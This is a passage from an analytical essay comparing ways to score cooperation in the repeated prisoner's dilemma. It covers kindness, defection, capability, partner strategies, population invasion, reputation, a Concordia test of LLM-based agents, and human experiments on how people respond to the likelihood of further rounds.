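- Against AllC, the equitable payoff is halfway between 0 and 3, so kindness is (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5, the highest score possible.
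- Against AllD, it is halfway between 1 and 5, so kindness is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5 again.
- Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is best for both players, so it is the only efficient choice. The equitable payoff is 3 and kindness is 0.
- Against grim trigger, the efficient choices give the co-player between 3 and 4.5. The equitable payoff is 3.75 and kindness is (3 − 3.75)/3.6 = −0.21.

Always cooperating with tit-for-tat gets a kindness score of 0, because defecting would have hurt both players and refraining from that is not generous. This fits the idea that we do nobody a favour by doing what is best for ourselves. Rabin makes a related point with a game in which one player can only cooperate, so the other feels no gratitude and defects. Tit-for-tat's co-player is in a slightly different position, because it could defect and accept a lower payoff.

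The score against grim trigger is harder to defend. It rates the AllC player as slightly unkind because the player did not provoke its co-player into defecting and then submit to exploitation. Kosoy's coefficient has the same problem in a milder form.

Kindness has an advantage over the other scores because it depends on what the player believes. Suppose a player always cooperates with an AllC co-player because it wrongly thinks it is facing tit-for-tat. It forgoes 2 a round and its Kosoy coefficient is 1, just as if it had cooperated out of generosity, but its kindness is 0. That seems right for someone who cooperated only to avoid punishment. But kindness doesn't fully distinguish motives, since a player who knows it is facing tit-for-tat and would have cooperated anyway also gets 0.

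### Opportunities to defect

In *What counts as defection?* (2020), Turner sets out a definition that combines the player's gain with the effect on everybody. He credits the formal version to Michael Dennis. Start with a pair of strategies and a set of weights that fix how much each player's payoff counts. A player defects by switching to another strategy if two conditions hold:

- the player's own payoff rises;
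- the weighted total of all the players' payoffs falls.

By this definition, players cooperate when they keep to a pair of strategies even though at least one of them has an opportunity to defect. *Defection*, in the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, similarly describes defection as an action that can raise an individual's payoff but has a socially inefficient result. The entry also lists "cheating" and "selfish" as synonyms, although neither definition mentions a motive.

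Turner's definition is for games in which each player makes one choice. To apply it to a repeated game, we can treat whole strategies as the choices and, to begin with, weight the players equally. Two AllC players then count as cooperating, because either could earn 5 instead of 3 by switching to AllD, lowering the joint payoff from 6 to 5, and neither does.

When AllC meets a punisher, only the punisher could gain at the expense of the joint payoff, by switching to AllD and reducing it to 5. The match still counts as cooperation, but only because the punisher passes up that gain.

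If a second tit-for-tat player replaces the AllC player, the moves stay the same and both players still earn 3 a round, but neither can gain by switching strategies, so neither has an opportunity to defect. By this definition, their play doesn't count as cooperative, even though they cooperate every round. *What counts as defection?* notes that the same is true of any equilibrium.

The verdict on the two tit-for-tat players also depends on δ. At δ = 0.6, either player could earn 3.13 a round by alternating between defection and cooperation, which would lower the joint payoff to 5. Because they have this opportunity to defect, they count as cooperating as long as they don't take it. Two impatient tit-for-tat players therefore count as cooperating and two patient ones don't, even if both pairs make exactly the same moves. This makes some sense if cooperation means resisting temptation, but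 much less if it means working together reliably, since the patient pair is more dependable.

AllC against AllD produces another awkward result. The AllD player already earns the maximum of 5, but the AllC player could switch to AllD, gain 1 and lower the joint payoff from 5 to 2. Because the pair of strategies survives despite that opportunity, the match counts as cooperation, even though one side defects in every round. This happens because the definition describes the pair. To judge a player, we should ask whether that player had an opportunity to defect and passed it up. AllC passes up such an opportunity against AllC and AllD, but has none against the punishers.

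Those answers agree with forgone payoff, but the second condition in Turner's definition removes one of forgone payoff's weaknesses. AllD forgoes 1.6 a round against grim trigger, which on its own might suggest generosity. But switching to AllC would raise the joint payoff from 2.3 to 6, so the switch would not be a defection and AllD gets no credit for not switching.

The result depends heavily on treating whole strategies as the choices. If we apply the definition to each round separately, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 and lowers that round's joint payoff by 1, whatever happens afterwards. Everyone in an unbroken run of mutual cooperation then has an opportunity to defect in every round, so the two tit-for-tat players do count as cooperating. But this leaves out the punishment, just as external regret does, so whole strategies are the better unit for studying how punishment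 affects the player's choice.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. One commenter on Turner's post objected that we have no agreed way to compare different people's utilities, and that anybody could escape the charge of defection by claiming that the outcome matters more to them. For example, when an AllC player switches to AllD against another AllC player, it gains 2 points and the co-player loses 3. If we weight the switching player's points more than 1.5 times as heavily as the co-player's, the weighted total rises and the switch no longer counts as a defection.

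Turner replied that he was defining defection for a given set of weights, not claiming which weights are fair. The commenter preferred to ask whether a player deliberately moves to an inefficient outcome, because that requires no comparison between people. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes are efficient, including the two in which one player exploits the other. Efficiency alone can't distinguish cooperating from exploiting a cooperator, so a score that does seems to need some comparison between the players. The joint payoff also relies on such a comparison, because it weights the players equally.

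### How much of the attainable payoff the player earned

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study AI systems that act on behalf of different people. Such systems might get poor results because their preferences conflict or because they are bad at satisfying them, and the paper aims to separate these two causes. It measures a single agent's competence, which it calls individual capability, by where the agent's payoff falls between the lowest and highest payoffs it could have earned against the others' strategies.

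AllC could have earned between 3 and 5 against another AllC player, and between 0 and 1 against AllD. It earned the minimum against both, so its capability is 0. The range is 1.4 to 3 against tit-for-tat and 0.5 to 3 against grim trigger. AllC earned the maximum against both, so its capability is 1.

AllC therefore scores well on capability exactly where it gets no credit for forgone payoff, because capability is 1 minus the forgone payoff as a fraction of the range. Both scores depend on whether the player could have earned more, but forgone payoff counts giving up payoff as generosity, while capability counts it as a lack of skill. Capability also ignores the size of the sacrifice. AllC gives up 2 against AllC and 1 against AllD, but its capability is 0 in both matches because no strategy would have earned less.

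A capability of 0 is a fair criticism only if the points represent everything the player wants. If the player cares equally about its own points and the co-player's, AllC gets the highest possible total in all four matches, so its capability is 1 in each. A score of 0 may therefore mean that the player is incompetent, or that it cares about something the payoff table leaves out. The same caution applies to the punishers. Against AllC, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each earn 3 when they could have earned 5, and nothing they could do would earn less than 3, so their capability is also 0.

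Sourbut and colleagues have a separate measure of how well agents do together, called collective capability. In these matches, it rescales the players' average payoff so that 1, which each gets in the worst equilibrium, becomes 0, and 3, which each gets when both always cooperate, becomes 1. The four matches score 1, 0.75, 1 and 1. By design, the measure doesn't depend on how agents work together, whether by making commitments, communicating or relying on norms and institutions, so a pair that cooperates because of a threat can score as high as a pair of altruists.

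They also explain that capability is hard to infer from behaviour because we need to compare what the agents achieved with alternatives we may never see. Their estimate for an individual agent compares its payoff with the best payoff observed against the same co-players, which gives only an upper limit on its capability. If AllC is the only strategy we have seen, the best observed payoff against either AllC or grim trigger is AllC's own 3. The limit is therefore 3/3 = 1 in both matches, although the true capability is 0 against AllC and 1 against grim trigger.

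Most of the table has the same problem. From the moves and payoffs alone, an observer could calculate only the share of cooperative moves, the joint payoff, and the payoff the player gave up, holding the co-player's moves fixed. All three are the same whether the co-player uses AllC, tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

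## Score the strategy beyond the single match

If we know a player's whole strategy, or how the player behaves with many different co-players, we can work out what the player would do in situations that a single match never reached, and what would happen to a population in which many players used the same strategy.

It can be fair to mark a player down for moves it never makes, because the unused part of a strategy still has effects. A tit-for-tat player who never retaliates has hurt nobody, but its readiness to retaliate determines whether a co-player could gain by defecting. It will also retaliate as soon as somebody defects by mistake or a less friendly co-player defects on purpose.

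### What a pair does after a defection

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* defines a cooperative pair of strategies for players who remember only the previous round. That round had one of four outcomes: both cooperated, both defected, or one of the two defected alone. Start the pair from each of these outcomes in turn, whether or not the players would ever have got there by themselves, and let the strategies run. The pair is cooperative if it meets two conditions:

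- mutual defection is not an absorbing state, meaning that the players don't stay there for ever once they reach it;
- from no starting point does either player go on for ever getting the sucker's payoff more than half the time.

If AllC and tit-for-tat start from mutual defection, AllC cooperates in the next round while tit-for-tat copies the last defection, so AllC gets 0. Tit-for-tat then copies AllC's cooperation, and both players cooperate from then on. The other starting points also lead to mutual cooperation within two rounds, so this pair passes.

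AllC and grim trigger fail as a pair because grim trigger can exploit AllC permanently. After any outcome except mutual cooperation, grim trigger defects forever, while AllC keeps cooperating and earns 0 in every round. The pair does meet the other condition, that mutual defection isn't absorbing, because AllC leaves it at once.

Two tit-for-tat players fail because mutual defection is absorbing: each goes on copying the other's last defection. (If only one of them has defected, they take turns exploiting each other. Each then gets the sucker's payoff exactly half the time, which the definition allows.)

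| Pair | What follows mutual defection | Cooperative? |
|---|---|---|
| AllC and AllC | Mutual cooperation at once | Yes |
| AllC and tit-for-tat | One exploited round, then mutual cooperation | Yes |
| AllC and grim trigger | AllC exploited for ever | No |
| AllC and AllD | AllC exploited for ever | No |
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | Mutual defection for ever | No |
| Grim trigger and grim trigger | Mutual defection for ever | No |

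AllC makes the same moves and earns the same 3 points a round with tit-for-tat and with grim trigger, but only its pair with tit-for-tat counts as cooperative. Both co-players threaten to punish defection, so the threat alone can't disqualify a pair. The difference is that tit-for-tat's punishment can end and grim trigger's can't. Nothing AllC does can make grim trigger forgive, so the verdict is better read as applying to the pair than to AllC.

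The definition comes from a simulation study in which simple learning algorithms played each other for a million rounds at a time. Depending on the run, an algorithm moved at random 1% to 10% of the time instead of using what it had learned. Accidental defections were therefore common, and a pair that couldn't recover from them would not have cooperated for long.

Most of the cooperative pairs that emerged were of three types. In one, both players used AllC. In another, both used win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1. If one of these players defects, both defect in the next round and then go back to cooperating. In the third type, the players kept switching between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

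It's odd to call these last pairs cooperative. They defect in every other round and average about 2 points each, while two tit-for-tat players who never defect don't qualify. The definition may also have been chosen partly for convenience, since the study's results showed no comparably clear pattern when unforgiving strategies such as grim trigger were counted. The definition works well as a test of whether cooperation can restart, but it is a poor measure of how much cooperation there is.

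### Partner strategies

Another way to judge a strategy is by what a co-player can get out of it. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, does this using long-run average payoffs, without discounting. He calls a plan agreeable if it always cooperates after a round in which both players cooperated. AllC, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are all agreeable and AllD is not. Akin then defines two stricter properties, which must hold whatever the co-player does:

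- An agreeable plan is of *Nash type* if the co-player can never average more than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation.
- An agreeable plan is *good* if, whenever the co-player averages at least R, both players average exactly R.

AllC has neither property, because an AllD co-player averages 5 against it, which is more than R (3). Tit-for-tat is good, because a co-player averages only 1 against it by always defecting and 2.5 by alternating between cooperation and defection. To average 3, the co-player has to cooperate in almost every round, and then tit-for-tat gets 3 as well.

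A forgiving version of tit-for-tat can be of Nash type without being good. Suppose it overlooks one defection in three, and the co-player alternates between defecting and cooperating. The co-player earns 5 each time it defects. When it cooperates, the forgiving player cooperates only one time in three, so the co-player earns 1 on average. Over both rounds the co-player averages 3, the same as it would get from steady cooperation, but the forgiving player averages only about 2.17. The strategy is of Nash type because the co-player can't gain by exploiting it, but it isn't good because the co-player can exploit it at no loss. Forgiving slightly less often would make it good.

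*Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) calls a strategy a *partner* if both players can share the best joint outcome equally and a co-player who tries for an unequal split ends up with less. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) uses "partner" and "good" for the same strategies. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, whose authors include both Akin and Hilbe, has a slightly weaker definition, in which a partner never defects first and is in Nash equilibrium with itself. Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three is a partner by that definition, though it isn't good in Akin's sense. AllC is not a partner by any of these definitions, since a player who meets AllC can always earn 5 by defecting.

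A partner can forgive some defections. In the donation game, a player who cooperates gives up c so that the other player gains b. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* gives the condition for a strategy that reacts only to the co-player's last move to be a partner: it must always return cooperation, and it may answer defection with cooperation at most a fraction 1 − c/b of the time. If c is 1 and b is 3, it can forgive up to two defections in three. A player who counts the co-player's defections over the last n rounds must lower its chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb) for each one. With the same payoffs and a memory of two rounds, it can still cooperate five times in six after one defection and two times in three after two. AllC is not a partner because its chance of cooperating never falls after a defection.

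Simply waiting longer before retaliating doesn't solve the problem. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a co-player who alternates between cooperating and defecting never triggers it and averages 4 in the game used here. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) group it with AllC and suggest calling both submissive, because they never earn more than the co-player. Neither is a partner or a *rival*, which is a strategy, such as AllD, that never earns less than the co-player.

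Whether a strategy is a partner also depends on the game. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger is still a partner but tit-for-tat is not, because a player earns more against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation than by always cooperating. Hilbe and his co-authors list win-stay lose-shift among the partners when cooperation is profitable enough and another round is likely enough. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it narrowly fails to qualify. A player who defects against it gains 2 and then loses 2 one round later, and at δ = 0.9 that later loss is worth only 1.8.

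The next table sets the two standards side by side at δ = 0.9, using the weaker definition of a partner.

| Strategy | Cooperative pair with a copy of itself | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| AllC | Yes | No |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Yes | No |
| Tit-for-tat | No | Yes |
| Grim trigger | No | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in five | Yes | Yes |

The two definitions lead to opposite verdicts on the first four strategies. The pair definition guards against cooperation that can't restart, and the partner definition guards against exploitation. The last row shows that a player can avoid both dangers by usually retaliating and sometimes forgiving, which can restart cooperation without making defection worthwhile.

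### How AllC opens a population to defectors

An AllC player loses nothing by being exploitable while nobody exploits it. Its exploitability can still harm other players, but this effect appears only in a population. Suppose many players meet in random pairs, each pair plays a repeated game at δ = 0.9, and players tend to copy strategies that earn more. If everyone uses either tit-for-tat or AllC, all players cooperate and earn 3 a round. Neither strategy has an advantage, so their shares of the population drift up and down by chance. Hilbe and colleagues describe how this drift can favour defectors by letting AllC spread, after which AllD can invade.

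Let x be the share of AllC players, and let a single AllD player arrive. It earns 5 a round against AllC and 1.4 against tit-for-tat, so on average it gets

5x + 1.4(1 − x) = 1.4 + 3.6x

AllD earns more than the 3 that everyone else earns when x is above 1.6/3.6, or about 44%, so it spreads. Below that level, it earns less and tends to die out.

For other values of δ, the limit is 1 − 1/(2δ), which rises with δ but never passes one half. Defectors can therefore invade a population in which most people always cooperate, however patient the players are.

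AllC can reach 45 players by luck. In a population of 99 tit-for-tat players and one AllC player, the two strategies earn equal payoffs, so each change in the number of AllC players is as likely to be up as down. The number therefore has a 1/45 chance, or about 2%, of reaching 45 before it reaches 0. That chance is small for any one AllC player, but if new ones keep appearing, AllC will eventually reach 45.

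What happens next depends on how many tit-for-tat players remain. Suppose the population is 50% AllC, 40% tit-for-tat and 10% AllD. The AllD players average 3.16 a round, the tit-for-tat players 2.79 and the AllC players 2.70. AllD grows, mainly at the expense of the AllC players it exploits. Once they are gone, AllD has only tit-for-tat and other defectors to play against, and tit-for-tat earns more than AllD as long as it makes up more than about 6% of the population. Cooperation can then recover. If AllC had already displaced nearly all the tit-for-tat players, too few would remain for cooperation to recover, and defection would take over.

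AllD can also be replaced. Hilbe and colleagues point out that a version of tit-for-tat which defects in the first round does just as well among defectors as AllD does. It can therefore spread by chance, and more cooperative strategies can follow it. They conclude that cooperation comes and goes in cycles.

Partner strategies still do well in such populations. Hilbe and colleagues cite a proof that in large populations without discounting, a newcomer's chance of taking over from a partner strategy is at most 1/N, where N is the number of players. But 1/N is also the chance of taking over when payoffs make no difference, as is the case for AllC among tit-for-tat players. The proof therefore rules out invaders with an advantage, but AllC could still take over by luck. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports simulations of players with one, two and three rounds of memory, in which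 evolution strongly favoured partners.

### Does AllC free-ride on punishers?

AllC does well among tit-for-tat players only while AllD is rare. Tit-for-tat keeps AllD rare by punishing it, and AllC does none of the punishing. A critic could therefore call the AllC player a free rider on the protection others provide, rather than the most cooperative member of the population.

A free rider in the usual sense also avoids the loss that comes with contributing, but AllC doesn't here. Against an AllD player, tit-for-tat earns 0.9 a round and AllC earns 0. Refusing to cooperate with a defector is in the punisher's own interest, so AllC, which does nothing to deter defectors, suffers more from them than the punisher does.

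The charge is stronger when punishing lowers the punisher's own score. If punishers cooperate with everybody and give up 1 point a round to fine a defector, they earn −1 a round against a player who defects despite the fines, while AllC still earns 0. As long as any such defectors remain, AllC outscores the punishers and displaces them, even though its own safety depends on them.

The fault in playing AllC among tit-for-tat players is more like that of declining a vaccine, which puts the person who declines at the greatest risk but also makes an outbreak more likely for everyone else. In a population of 100, each tit-for-tat player who switches to AllC adds about 0.036 points a round to a lone defector's expected score. One switch does no noticeable harm, but once 45 players have switched, defecting scores higher than cooperating.

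AllC's defenders can reply that it also helps by ending feuds that begin with a mistake. A feud between two tit-for-tat players lowers their joint payoff from 6 a round to 5. At δ = 0.9, the total loss is 10 points, unless another mistake ends the feud. If one of the two is an AllC player instead, the pair loses 1 point when the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake and 1.9 when the AllC player does.

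This contribution also makes the population problem worse. When players make occasional mistakes, AllC is the best response to tit-for-tat, so it no longer depends on chance to spread among tit-for-tat players. It earns more than they do, and its share grows steadily towards the level at which AllD can invade, even though the players are better off with each other.

Tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in five also ends feuds, though somewhat more slowly than AllC, and AllD earns only 2.12 a round against it. So the reply shows that AllC does some good, but not that doing so requires unconditional cooperation. The charge of free-riding seems too strong to me where punishers earn back what they lose by punishing, since AllC then gains nothing by leaving the punishing to others. Either way, AllC contributes nothing to deterrence.

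### When strangers see the record

In many populations, two players meet only once, so neither can punish the other, but their reputations may still matter. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study a large population in which each player sees a few of its partner's past moves against other people. They also assume that a small fraction of players are committed to a fixed behaviour whatever it earns them, which could be always cooperating.

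With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a clean record earns a player worse treatment. Defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, and it damages the player's own reputation equally in both cases. Someone who is willing to defect at all will therefore prefer to do it to partners who seem likely to cooperate, which means those with the best records. A player who always defects then gets better treatment than one who cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. Heller and Mohlin prove that in games of this kind, if players base their moves only on what they see of the partner's record, always defecting is the only equilibrium that survives small disturbances.

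Showing both sides of each past encounter supports cooperation only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is less than half of what the cooperator loses. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so showing both sides isn't enough.

Heller and Mohlin find one kind of record that can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. It shows only how a partner treated people who cooperated. Players can therefore defect against a defector without harming their reputation, and AllC gets no credit for cooperating with one. Rating players by their share of cooperative moves would instead lower the score of anyone who retaliates, so a community that made these ratings public would discourage the behaviour that keeps defectors in check.

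### Mixed populations of AI agents

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, turn the idea of judging a strategy in a population into a test. Concordia is a simulator in which agents built on language models talk and act in plain English, while another model, the Game Master, decides what happens as a result. The test places the agent under study, called the focal agent, with players that follow a background strategy chosen by the designers. There are two kinds of scenario:

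- In a *resident* scenario, copies of the focal agent form the majority. If the background players are cooperative, the scenario tests whether cooperation remains stable; if they are not, it tests whether the focal agents can resist them.
- In a *visitor* scenario, the background players form the majority and the focal agent has to fit in with them.

The background strategies imitate familiar human types, such as naive altruists, stubborn people and conditional cooperators. The designers decide beforehand which strategies count as cooperative in each setting. The score is the proportion of all agents, focal and background, that play jointly cooperative strategies.

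We can see how AllC would fare by applying the same scheme to five players who each play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with all the others. We count a player as jointly cooperative if most of its matches settle into mutual cooperation. Ben, one of the background players, always picks the strategy that gives him the highest payoff.

| Scenario | Score with AllC as focal strategy | Score with tit-for-tat as focal strategy |
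|---|---|---|
| Resident: four focal players and one tit-for-tat player | 100% | 100% |
| Resident: four focal players and one AllD player | 80% | 80% |
| Resident: four focal players and Ben | 80% | 100% |
| Visitor: one focal player and four AllC players | 100% | 100% |
| Visitor: one focal player and four tit-for-tat players | 100% | 100% |
| Visitor: one focal player and four AllD players | 0% | 0% |

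Only Ben treats the two strategies differently. He defects on AllC players and cooperates with tit-for-tat players because those choices raise his own score. An AllD player defects on everybody, so its presence lowers both strategies' scores equally, even though tit-for-tat resists. A test meant to detect AllC's weakness therefore needs background players who respond to incentives or a population that changes over time.

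AllC does better in the visitor scenarios. Among four tit-for-tat players it scores 100%, but so would Ben. Among four AllC players it still scores 100%, whereas Ben would defect on all of them and lower the score to 80%. A background of AllC players can therefore show whether a visitor cooperates only when it has to.

In most of the Concordia settings, however, no move is labelled as cooperation, so an agent has to work out what cooperating would mean before it can always cooperate. The five settings are a reality show made up of small games, a group of friends choosing a pub, fruit merchants haggling over prices, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance.

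Smith and colleagues used the protocol as the basis for a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, where 25 teams submitted agents. Unlike the ideal score, the contest ranked agents by their own returns, converted into chess-style Elo ratings. Smith and colleagues reasoned that these settings reward an individual who cooperates skilfully, but that doesn't always hold in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Visiting a group of four AllC players, AllC would earn 3 a round and Ben would earn 5, so a ranking by own returns would put Ben first. Visiting four AllD players, AllC would earn 0 and tit-for-tat 0.9. Some contestants complained that the ratings didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

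Before the contest, the designers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. They gave the reality show and the strike the label "discouraging antisocial behavior", which they defined as recognising uncooperative actions and sanctioning them appropriately so that cooperation can last. This label was associated with a drop of 10 to 20 percentage points in the average agent's expected score, as were the labels for persuasion, negotiation, coordination and following conventions. The lowest-scoring agents were also typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from a simple "rational agent" baseline mainly in persuasion.

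These results suggest that failing to enforce norms can hurt an agent's own returns, as we would expect from comparing AllC with tit-for-tat, but they are weak evidence about AllC itself. None of the teams that described their entries had built an agent that always cooperates, and the winning team said its agent looked for common ground while considering its own expected profit. The reality show and the strike were also labeled for persuasion and calculation, so the effect of enforcement is hard to isolate. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small language model from 2024 that sometimes produced irrelevant output, and we can infer little from their scores about what newer models can do. A low return in these settings also doesn't distinguish an agent that tolerated defectors, as AllC would, from one that punished the wrong player.

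## Test the player with the punishment removed

Against grim trigger at δ = 0.9, an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player, another grim trigger and a player who only wants points all cooperate in every round. Watching more rounds therefore can't distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that several explanations predict the same data.

Researchers who study human players face the same problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that if everyone in an experiment used grim trigger, we would see only cooperation and never learn how they respond to defection.

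People who read such records tend to reach a conclusion anyway. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, the experimenters showed people the moves from repeated games and asked them to build a strategy that fitted. When several fitted equally well, people tended to choose one that punishes. That is a good guess about most human players, but the moves they saw were equally consistent with the other strategies.

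To tell the players apart, we have to put them in situations where they would make different moves.

### The probes

Ada cooperates with everybody, and Ben works out which strategy will earn him the most against each co-player. Cleo, a reciprocator, uses tit-for-tat with everybody, even when she has nothing to gain by returning cooperation. All three know the payoffs, δ and any announcement about the game, and Ben also knows his co-player's strategy.

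| Situation | Ada | Cleo | Ben | Who stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger, δ = 0.9 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Nobody |
| AllC | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Ben |
| AllD | Cooperates | Cooperates once, then defects | Defects | Ada, and Cleo in round one |
| Grim trigger, with the last round announced | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects in the last round | Ben |
| Grim trigger, with one round hidden from it | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects in the hidden round | Ben |
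| Grim trigger, δ = 0.4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Ben |

Two matches are enough to separate all three players. The match with AllC separates Ben from the other two, and the match with AllD separates Ada from Cleo. The first round against AllD would also separate Cleo from Ben, but we shouldn't rely on it, because a reciprocator who knows she is facing a defector might reasonably defect from the start.

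The other probes are useful when we can't choose the co-player. Someone watching two business partners can't replace one of them with AllC, but the partnership may have a known end date, or one partner may be unable to check some of the other's work. None of these probes separates Ada from Cleo, because the co-player keeps cooperating and Cleo has no defection to respond to. To tell them apart, we need to see somebody defect on the player, even by accident.

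The tester also has to tell Ben that the punishment is gone, and Ben has to believe it. Otherwise, if he thinks the other player is likely enough to be playing grim trigger, he will cooperate with AllC for the whole game, because even one defection to find out would be too risky. A tester who secretly swaps the punisher for AllC and sees no defections may only have found a cautious player.

The probes also differ in how much a player must care about the co-player to cooperate. Suppose a player values each of the co-player's points at w of its own. Cooperating with AllC gives up 2 points a round and gives the co-player 3, so the player cooperates only if w is at least 2/3. The threshold is the same for the announced last round and the hidden round. Cooperating with AllD gives up only 1 point and gives the co-player 4, which lowers the threshold to 1/4. With grim trigger at δ = 0.4, cooperating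 gives up 0.4 points a round and gives the co-player 2.6, so the threshold is about 0.15. Reducing δ to 0.1 raises it to about 0.6.

A player with w = 1/2 would therefore cooperate with AllD in every round and exploit AllC in every round. This follows from the payoffs, because each point the player gives up adds more to a defector's score than to a cooperator's, though it looks perverse if we expect kindness to be returned. So passing one probe doesn't guarantee passing another, and a player who fails the AllC probe may still care about its co-player to some degree.

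### How people respond to δ and the payoffs

Most human experiments vary the incentives for whole groups instead of testing one person at a time. After each round, a computer ends the game with a fixed probability, and everyone gets a new partner when the game ends. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. They fitted equations that predict how often people cooperate in the first round. Putting the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 into those equations gives the following rates.

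| | First game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| One round only (δ = 0) | 43% | 10% |
| δ = 0.9 | 58% | 75% |

Removing future rounds makes a modest difference before people have any experience and a very large one by the fifteenth game. (Only 1,030 of the people played that many games, so the second column covers fewer experiments.) This growth with experience helps explain why early studies, in which each person played a single repeated game under each condition, found only a weak effect.

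It also matters whether δ is high enough to support cooperation. Where no equilibrium supported mutual cooperation, 34% of people cooperated in the first round of their first game and 14% in the first round of their seventh. Where one did, the figures were 51% and 49%. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette also found that cooperation declined in their own experiment when δ was too low to support it.

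The number of rounds alone doesn't explain this. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of the same expected length that ended at a known round. They also cooperated about four times as often at δ = 0.75 as in one-round games.

These results suggest that much human cooperation depends on what happens later, but we can't tell from them whether the people resemble Ben or Cleo. If δ falls below the threshold, the Bens start to defect. Every Cleo who meets one then defects too, and a Cleo who gives up on strangers after a few bad games will open the next game with defection. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner had done so. A group of conditional cooperators with a few selfish players can therefore show the same fall in average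 cooperation as an entirely selfish group.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain who defects either. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, grim trigger earns more than AllD if the chance of meeting another grim trigger player is above about 6%. Yet the fitted equations predict that a quarter of experienced players will open with defection. These players are probably losing money, and Dal Bó and Fréchette ask why some people fail to see how profitable cooperation would be.

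People respond to the payoff S, even though it has no effect on whether grim trigger deters defection. The more a cooperator stands to lose to a defector, the less often people cooperate, so they seem to be worried about meeting a defector. Proto and colleagues sorted people into two groups by their results on an intelligence test, in an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. At a high δ, the groups began alike, but the higher-scoring group learned to cooperate as they played more games. This difference did not appear at a lower δ. If that result holds up more widely, cooperation under the threat of punishment depends partly on working out which choice earns more.

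### What people do in the last round

Telling players which round is the last is the simplest way to remove punishment without changing anything else. In games with a fixed length, cooperation always drops close to zero in the final round, according to a study by Embrey and colleagues that Dal Bó and Fréchette cite. This drop doesn't occur in games that end at random.

This still leaves Cleo's position unclear, since she would also defect in the last round if her partner had defected just before. Reuben and Suetens dealt with this by asking people to choose their moves in advance, one for if the round turned out to be the last and another for if it didn't. One of the two players could also choose a different move depending on what the other player did. The choices of that player correspond closely to the types in the table above:

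- Ada would cooperate in every case.
- Cleo would cooperate whenever the other player did, even in the last round.
- Ben would cooperate only if the game might continue.

People cooperated more when the round was not the last. Only a small percentage behaved like Cleo and cooperated when they knew that the other player was cooperating and that it was the last round, so returning the favour could bring them nothing more. Reuben and Suetens classified the majority as selfish. Cabral and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of repeated game, in which either player could veto a round's payoffs.

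The design is better than a simple end-of-game comparison because it removes the excuse that the partner might defect. However, Reuben and Suetens chose payoffs for which no equilibrium supported cooperation even before the last round, so a perfectly informed Ben, paired with another Ben, would never have cooperated. The people who cooperated until the end did so strategically, for the sake of later rounds, but they were more optimistic than the theory allows.

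### Recovering strategies from moves

We can also look through a player's past games for times when a co-player defected, instead of creating a new situation. Dal Bó and Fréchette turned this idea into a statistical method that several research groups now use. The researcher lists some candidate strategies and assumes that each person uses one of them in every game but sometimes makes a mistake. A computer then finds the share of people using each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed moves most likely.

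Suppose somebody has cooperated for a hundred rounds with partners who also cooperated. AllC and grim trigger players are equally likely to do this, so those rounds don't help us tell which strategy the person is using. Now the same person meets a defector and defects in the next five rounds. If people make mistakes 5% of the time, an AllC player would do this with probability 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. A grim trigger player would do it with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. Those five rounds are enough to distinguish the two strategies. To distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, we would also need to see what the person does after the co-player goes back to cooperating.

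If the researcher leaves a popular strategy off the list of candidates, the method assigns most of its share to the listed strategy that most resembles it. To check the estimates, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had people specify their strategies directly while also playing round by round. The specified strategies broadly matched those the method estimated from people's moves.

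The next table gives the strategies people specified in five of the games from an earlier version of that study. The threshold is the lowest δ at which grim trigger deters defection, given the game's payoffs.

| Game | AllC | AllD | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.72, δ = 0.5 | 0% | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| Threshold 0.72, δ = 0.75 | 2% | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| Threshold 0.72, δ = 0.9 | 2% | 14% | 17% | 39% |
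| Threshold 0.08, δ = 0.5 | 3% | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| Threshold 0.08, δ = 0.75 | 8% | 12% | 35% | 30% |

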